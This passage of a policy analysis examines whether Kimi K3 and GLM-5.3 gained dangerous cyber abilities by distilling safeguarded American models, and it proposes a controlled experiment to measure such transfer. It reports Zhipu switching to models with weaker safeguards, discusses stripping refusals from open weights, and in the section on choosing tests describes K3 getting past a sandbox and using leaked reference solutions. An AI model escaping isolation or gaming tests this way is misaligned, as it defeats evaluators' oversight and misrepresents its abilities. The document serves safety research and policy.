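The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which solved nothing in one suite. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solutions by K3 on FrontierCyber, a harder set.

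These results are evidence against the claim that Fable's cyber skills reached K3, but much weaker evidence against distillation from Fable in general. When Fable's classifiers flag a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so Moonshot would have had trouble collecting Fable's best cyber work even if it had collected many of Fable's other outputs.

K3's weakness at exploits is not a sign of distillation from Fable either. GLM-5.2 had the same weakness, and it came out in June, too early for Fable to have contributed much.

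Some of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 might still come from distilling an American model. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected replies contain little about those subjects. But K3 is also an extremely large model from a different company, with different training. On the simulated network, it closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, and there is no way to tell how much of that gain came from Claude. The right baseline would be a version of K3 trained without Claude's replies, which only Moonshot could make.

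The institutes treated these results as preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, UK AISI planned to test K3, once its weights were public, on the tasks it had used to measure GLM-5.2's lag.

### Zhipu's search for a teacher

Zhipu's campaign is smaller than Moonshot's but much more revealing. In June, Zhipu was extracting reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 to train its GLM models. Over ten days, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up. Zhipu also had Claude judge answers, write tasks and score training data.

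Then, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of software vulnerabilities to build "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which a solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They wanted a frontier model to solve the exercises, and they tried Fable 5 first.

Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Anthropic observed Zhipu's employees switching to Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The unnamed model solved the exercises, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

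This is the only public case in which a laboratory is known to have tried to take a specific dangerous skill from a model whose developer was withholding it. The attempt apparently failed, which suggests that Fable's safeguards worked. This account comes from Anthropic, which built the safeguards, but in the same passage the company makes the awkward admission that Zhipu considered Opus 4.6 easier to use.

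It is less reassuring for everyone else, because Zhipu needed only a good enough teacher model, and Fable was its first choice but not its only option. If several companies sell models with similar skills, what a determined laboratory can learn depends on the weakest safeguards among them.

In August Z.ai (Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills led the company to delay releasing the weights. So the company sought a dangerous skill from an American model and shortly afterwards published a model that had it. This is the closest public case to the feared path.

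One remaining gap is that the unnamed American model's developer may not have been withholding the skill. Students and professionals often solve hacking exercises, so a developer might let its model help with them while blocking attacks on real systems. In that case Zhipu copied, without permission, an ability that was on sale to any customer, and no safeguard failed.

The other gap is that Zhipu may not have needed the teacher much. Software can check whether a solver has found the hidden text, so these exercises are well suited to reinforcement learning, and they would fit Axios' description of how GLM-5.3 was trained. The model might have become nearly as good through reinforcement learning alone, or it might have needed the American model's solutions to start on problems it could not solve at all.

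Zhipu could settle this by training GLM-5.3 on the exercises without the collected solutions. GLM-5.2's results on ExploitBench and the simulated network are public, so outsiders can run GLM-5.3 on the same tests and measure how much the family improved over the summer. They still could not tell how much of the improvement came from the teacher and how much from practice.

GLM-5.2 itself is a poor candidate, because the campaign Anthropic describes came too late to explain much of it.

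### Refusals, and who could run an altered copy

Attackers have little reason to remove refusals from K3 or GLM-5.2 for cyberattacks, since both models already refuse so little. Biology may be different, but the institutes' assessment of K3 did not cover it.

SC Media reports that a start-up sells a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, but the report includes no published measurements, so the claim still rests on the seller's description. A convincing demonstration that refusals can be removed from K3 would have to use a subject on which the original model does refuse.

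Hardware limits who could carry one out. Even compressed, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so loading it would require at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. With eight chips per server, that means three servers, which would leave a little memory for the conversation.

K3's design makes it easier to run than its size suggests. TecnoAndroid reports that the model consists partly of 896 "experts", sections of the network that operators can spread over many chips, and that it needs unusually little memory to keep track of a long text. A model of this type uses only a few experts for each token, which saves computation, but operators must still store all of them because the next token may need different ones.

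Retraining K3 would usually take considerably more memory than running it. Hosting companies, governments and well-funded universities have enough hardware to do it, and a criminal group with money could rent it. A person with a gaming computer could not run K3, altered or not, but could use a copy that somebody else hosts. Few people could therefore remove K3's refusals, but how many could use the altered model depends on whether one of them offers it to others.

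### Grades for each link

K3 has been accused more directly of learning from Fable, but GLM-5.3 is more clearly connected to a dangerous skill. "Not established" again means the sources discussed here do not settle the point.

| Link | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies taken from models on general sale | Accusation from private logs | Inference from public behaviour | Accusation from private logs |
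| Replies taken from Fable 5 | Government accusation without published records; Anthropic does not mention Fable in Moonshot's case | No public evidence | Accusation from private logs, of an attempt that Zhipu gave up |
| Replies used to train this model | Government accusation; inference from public behaviour | Inference from public behaviour | Accusation from private logs, which does not show what went into the final model |
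| Dangerous ability learned from the teacher | No public evidence; cyber skills well below the leading American models | No public evidence | No public evidence, but Zhipu sought cyber skills and the model has them |
| Weights public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals removed | Not established; unnecessary for the cyber tasks tested | Not established; it refused none of SaferAI's tasks | Claimed by a seller, without measurements |

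## What a complete case study would have to show

The public cases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 lack a record of what went into each model and a copy of each trained without the teacher's replies. Investigators might be able to obtain the record for a model that is already public, but producing the copy requires an experiment.

### Investigating a published model

Investigators would start with one set of weights, then look for the teacher model it was distilled from and any altered versions made from it. They should identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. Otherwise they could easily collect evidence about three slightly different models, such as a hosted preview, the published release and an altered copy of a later update.

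| Evidence needed | Who holds it | Why it is not public | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logs | The teacher's developer, cloud companies, resellers | Customers' privacy, legal limits on disclosure, fear of revealing how detection works | An independent auditor inspects a sample on the developer's premises |
| The student's training records | The student's developer and its data suppliers | Trade secrets; the records could also support sanctions | A test of whether the weights favour the logged replies; testimony from staff or suppliers |
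| Identified weights | Anyone, if the model is open | They are public | Nothing needed |
| An identified modified version | Whoever altered the model, and often anyone who downloads it | Often public, but poorly documented | Investigators alter the identified weights themselves in a secure setting |
| Tests of each model | Developers and government institutes | The tasks and correct answers may be dangerous | Cyber tests that software can mark; harmless tasks that need similar skills |

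No single company has complete logs. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. Routing services such as OpenRouter split one customer's requests among several hosts, and may be the only companies that know who sent them. American companies also hesitate to pool their logs, because the Stored Communications Act limits what they may disclose about customers and because they worry about antitrust law.

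CNAS proposes that companies share account details and hashes of suspicious prompts, but not the prompts themselves. This could help them recognise the same campaign across several services. It would not help test whether a student model had trained on particular replies, because that test needs the full text of the replies. But a developer can run the test on downloaded weights without sharing the replies with anyone, and an auditor could observe.

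The training records matter because a laboratory may use only a fraction of what it collects. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that all the text used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens.

Investigators who resort to comparing behaviour should include a model known not to be the teacher. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes an open Qwen model trained on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks. On one measure, its resemblance to Claude rose by 1.36, but its resemblance to DeepSeek's R1, which was not its teacher, also rose, by 0.81. On another measure, the increases were 0.23 and 0.20. Training on good examples had apparently made the student more like capable models in general.

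The link from the published weights to an altered copy is easier to check than the distillation step, because the copy usually keeps most of the original weights. Fingerprinting methods that fail to detect distillation can therefore work well here.

Even with all five kinds of evidence, investigators could not tell how much of the student's dangerous ability came from the teacher. CNAS writes that measuring this would require training the same starting model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders lack the starting model, the laboratory's other training data and the teacher's replies, so a version trained without the distilled data would exist only if the laboratory had made one.

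### Training the same model twice

A willing developer or a government institute could make the missing comparison in a secure setting, without releasing the resulting models. It would train one copy of a base model on the teacher's replies and another on an equal amount of other text, with identical settings. It would then test both before and after removing their refusals.

The base model should be older than the teacher, so that it can't already have learned from the teacher. For example, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b ten months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The teacher's safeguards should stay on while it produces the training data, since outsiders would face them too.

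Comparing two copies of one model rules out most other explanations for a gain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little computing power to catch up: develop better algorithms and data, copy other laboratories' innovations, or use those laboratories' models, for instance by training on their outputs. If both copies are trained with the same algorithms, any difference between them must come from the training text or from chance.

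Choosing the training data for the second copy, the control student, is harder. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* used two kinds of control, one trained on chemistry textbooks and one on the student model's own answers, with roughly similar amounts of text. A Llama model trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed 38.8% of the gap to its teacher, while the controls gained little or got worse, so most of the gain probably came from Claude.

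That study is the closest published precedent, but it leaves two gaps. The students had already lost their refusals before training, so the researchers could not measure the effect of removing them. The self-taught control also wrote its own questions as well as the answers, so Claude's student may have done better partly because Claude wrote better questions.

A control can also show that a model's improvement didn't depend on a stronger teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report that a model trained on its own outputs became as good at financial reasoning as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. Their company promotes its own finance models, and finance is very different from weapons. Still, without the self-taught model, the researchers could have credited the whole gain to the Chinese teacher.

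The best control for a case study is probably a student trained on the same questions, with answers from the best freely available model. A laboratory that lost access to Claude would face much the same choice. The questions should be the same because good questions are valuable in themselves. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that obtaining prompts is often the hardest part of building a training set.

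The two sets of answers should also be similar in total length. When Rawat and colleagues trained students to test their detection method, they cut every teacher's replies at 2,048 tokens so that teachers that wrote longer replies would not be easier to recognise. In a test of ability, cutting replies short could remove the most useful reasoning, so matching the total amount of text would be better.

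A stricter control would use two versions of the teacher that differ only in the dangerous skill. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* similarly repeats its experiment with a teacher that had not trained on the test's subject. If students of both teachers improve equally, the improvement comes from distillation in general. Moonshot could try this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it has compared with a similar version whose training data kept the cyber material.

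Researchers should test the students twice, after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that a teacher's text mostly gives a student a start in a new subject, and that a large and growing share of the student's final performance comes from later training. If the control student catches up during reinforcement learning, the teacher has saved the laboratory time and money without making the final model more dangerous.

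### Testing the models side by side

The scores in the table are invented. Each is the percentage of dangerous tasks that a model completes correctly. "Protections" means refusal training, plus external safeguards for the teacher.

| Model | With protections | Without protections |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4 | 80 |
| Student before distillation | 3 | 20 |
| Distilled student | 12 | 44 (the modified student) |
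| Control student | 8 | 35 |
| Best open model already available | 25 | 38 |

The difference between the teacher's two scores measures how much its developer is withholding. If the public version scored 75 instead of 4, anyone who wanted help with these tasks could ask it. Researchers have to remove the teacher's refusals as well as its external safeguards for this comparison, or the second score will be too low.

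The distilled student scored 12 with its refusals and 44 once they were removed, which shows how much they had lowered its score. Testing it on a set of harmless tasks would show whether removing them also damaged the model.

To measure what the student learned, researchers should compare scores without protections. Otherwise a model that had learned to refuse less would appear to have become more capable. The original gap between student and teacher is 80 − 20, or 60 points. Distillation raised the student's score by 24 points, which seems to close 40% of the gap. But the control student gained 15 points without the teacher, or 25% of the gap. The teacher's contribution is therefore

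(44 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 9 / 60 = 15%

A report that gave only the 40% would exaggerate the teacher's contribution by a factor of more than two and a half.

The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. On a test of 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 44 and 35 is about 13.5 points. With 400 tasks it falls to about 7. With 41, the number in ExploitBench, it would be about 21, although ExploitBench also gives partial credit. Giving both students the same tasks reduces the margin if they tend to succeed on the same ones. Researchers should also train several copies of each student, because two runs on identical data can turn out differently.

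It would be useful to train another student on replies from the teacher without its safeguards, to measure how much they reduce the transfer. In the chemistry study, students trained on openly harmful replies closed 50.9% of the gap and those trained only on harmless replies closed 33.7%, so the safeguards reduced the transfer by about a third. A student trained only on harmless replies from a newer Claude model did better than both groups, so the stronger teacher more than made up for the restriction.

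### What the release adds

A student model can learn a dangerous skill from a withheld model and still add nothing to what criminals can already download. In the example, the modified student scores 44 and the best existing open model scores 38 with its refusals removed, so publishing the student adds 6 points. The control student scores 35, so publishing it would have added nothing by this measure. The teacher accounts for 9 points of the modified student's score, but 3 of those only bring it level with the best open model.

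Researchers must also remove the existing open model's refusals before comparing it with the modified student. If they compared the student's 44 with the unmodified open model's 25, they would report an added risk of 19 points, about three times the correct figure.

Public tests compared K3 with GLM-5.2 but did not show where K3's ability came from. K3 scored 7.8 points higher on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder, although neither model took full control of any target. An average score can rise without any new attack becoming possible, or stay the same while a model learns an attack that no open model could carry out before. A case study should therefore also report which tasks only the new model completes.

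The comparison is also weaker if the existing open model was itself distilled from a closed one. Suppose five successive releases were all distilled from withheld models, and each scores 6 points higher than the last. Each gain looks small, but together they add up to 30 points. To account for this, researchers could make a second comparison with an older open model released before the suspected distillation.

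### Choosing tests and checking the results

Cyber tests suit a first study best because software can check whether an exploit worked and the targets can be simulated, but they still need careful isolation. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a security test in which K3 was supposed to have no internet access, but the barrier blocked only incoming connections. K3 found the test's reference solutions on GitHub and used them. A laboratory that missed this would have credited K3 with a skill it had not shown.

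Chemistry and biology answers are harder to mark. The chemistry study first counted how many important technical terms appeared in an answer, but this method caught only 10.5% of the mistakes that the researchers deliberately inserted. They then had another AI model compare each answer with reference answers, stage by stage, and this method caught 50.9%. The stage-by-stage comparison agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for counting terms and 72% for choosing the longer answer.

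Even the better method missed about half of the inserted mistakes, and a single mistake can make a procedure useless. Human experts should therefore grade at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers should also keep answers to similar lengths, as the chemistry study did, because a longer answer can look better without being more accurate.

A case study could include a harmless counterpart for each dangerous test, so that some of the checking can happen entirely in public. The same researchers tested their marking methods on about 2,000 expert-checked procedures for harmless chemicals from a scientific journal. The journal's correct procedures scored well below Claude's answers when marked by counting terms, but above them when marked by the comparison method.

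A case study could also include a repeat of the whole experiment on a harmless skill. Yu and colleagues released their models, data and evaluations, which was safe because the subject was finance. Outsiders could check a public version like this for errors in the method, while a second institute repeated the dangerous version in its own secure setting.

For the dangerous version, researchers can publish the design, total scores, margins of error and number of tasks, and keep the tasks and answers private. They should publish hashes of the tasks and marking rules before testing begins, so that inspectors can later confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. The chemistry study informed model developers before publication and withheld its exact tasks and marking criteria. Withholding them protects the public, but readers have to trust the researchers unless someone independent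 can inspect them.

### What would refute the chain

For a given set of models, any of these findings would refute part of the feared path:

- The student's developer never had the teacher's replies, or never trained on them. Release dates can sometimes show this, and Lambert thinks the timeline makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2.
- The distilled student does no better than the control, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a worrying difference.
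- The student learned the skill, but loses it when somebody removes its refusals.
- The modified student is no more dangerous than the open models people already have. The chain would then have happened, but the release would not have increased the danger.

Researchers should decide before testing how large a difference would be worrying. In the 100-task example, the teacher's true contribution could be anywhere from about −4.5 to 22.5 points. That result can't confirm or rule out a contribution from the teacher, although either side could quote it as support.

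One negative experiment would not rule out every model as a useful teacher. A student that gains nothing from a teacher's answers might still benefit if the teacher graded its outputs. Lambert adds that the strongest models are often not the best teachers, so a study that used only the newest model might miss an effect that a different teacher would have had.

### Who could run the study

CAISI and UK AISI came close to the required set of tests in their joint assessment of K3. But they had no version of K3 from before the suspected distillation and no control student. They also had no altered copy of K3, which they could not have made before Moonshot published the weights.

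UK AISI also has the skills to run the training. O'Brien and colleagues' paper on their experiment in filtering dangerous biology has ten authors, seven of whom list the institute as an affiliation. A distillation study would need much the same kind of training and testing as that experiment.

OpenAI has carried out two other parts of the experiment. In one study, it trained copies of one student on different versions of a teacher's output. In another, Wallace and colleagues compared an altered gpt-oss with existing open models. If OpenAI added a control student and the second study's comparison to the first study, it would have nearly the whole experiment.

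The Frontier Model Forum is better placed to help with the investigation than with the experiment. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign with the Forum and with government channels. The Forum's brief on distillation describes methods and targets but contains no measurements. According to CNAS, xAI was not a member in June, so the Forum could not see everything that leading American developers had recorded.

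The most obvious objection is cost. CNAS estimates that isolating the effect of distillation would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. A much cheaper experiment could start both students from the same published model, so that their pretraining is identical. Rawat and colleagues used two data-centre chips for each of their small students. Researchers could repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the teacher's contribution grows with model size. But they would miss any effect of teacher data used during pretraining, and the result might not hold for a model as large as K3.

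Secrecy is harder to overcome. Moonshot and Zhipu have little reason to hand over records that could lead to sanctions. The accusers may not need a complete case either. The US government can put a company on its export blacklist if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a fairly low standard and says the published record appears to meet it, but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved a model.

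CNAS argues that governments should not wait for complete information, since well-run companies would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it did not benefit them. This spending is reasonable evidence that the laboratories expected some benefit, but it does not show that they acquired a dangerous capability. A sanction that depends on that claim should have better support.

The companies with the best logs also have the strongest interest in the result. Business Standard writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorised distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence after the White House accused Moonshot. CAISI is part of the government that made the accusation, so UK AISI would be more credible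 as the study's leader, even though the two institutes work together.

Anthropic or OpenAI could supply the teacher model and its replies, while UK AISI chooses the tasks, trains the student models and decides when to publish. The company would have to agree in advance that AISI could publish a result showing that the students had learned nothing dangerous from its model.
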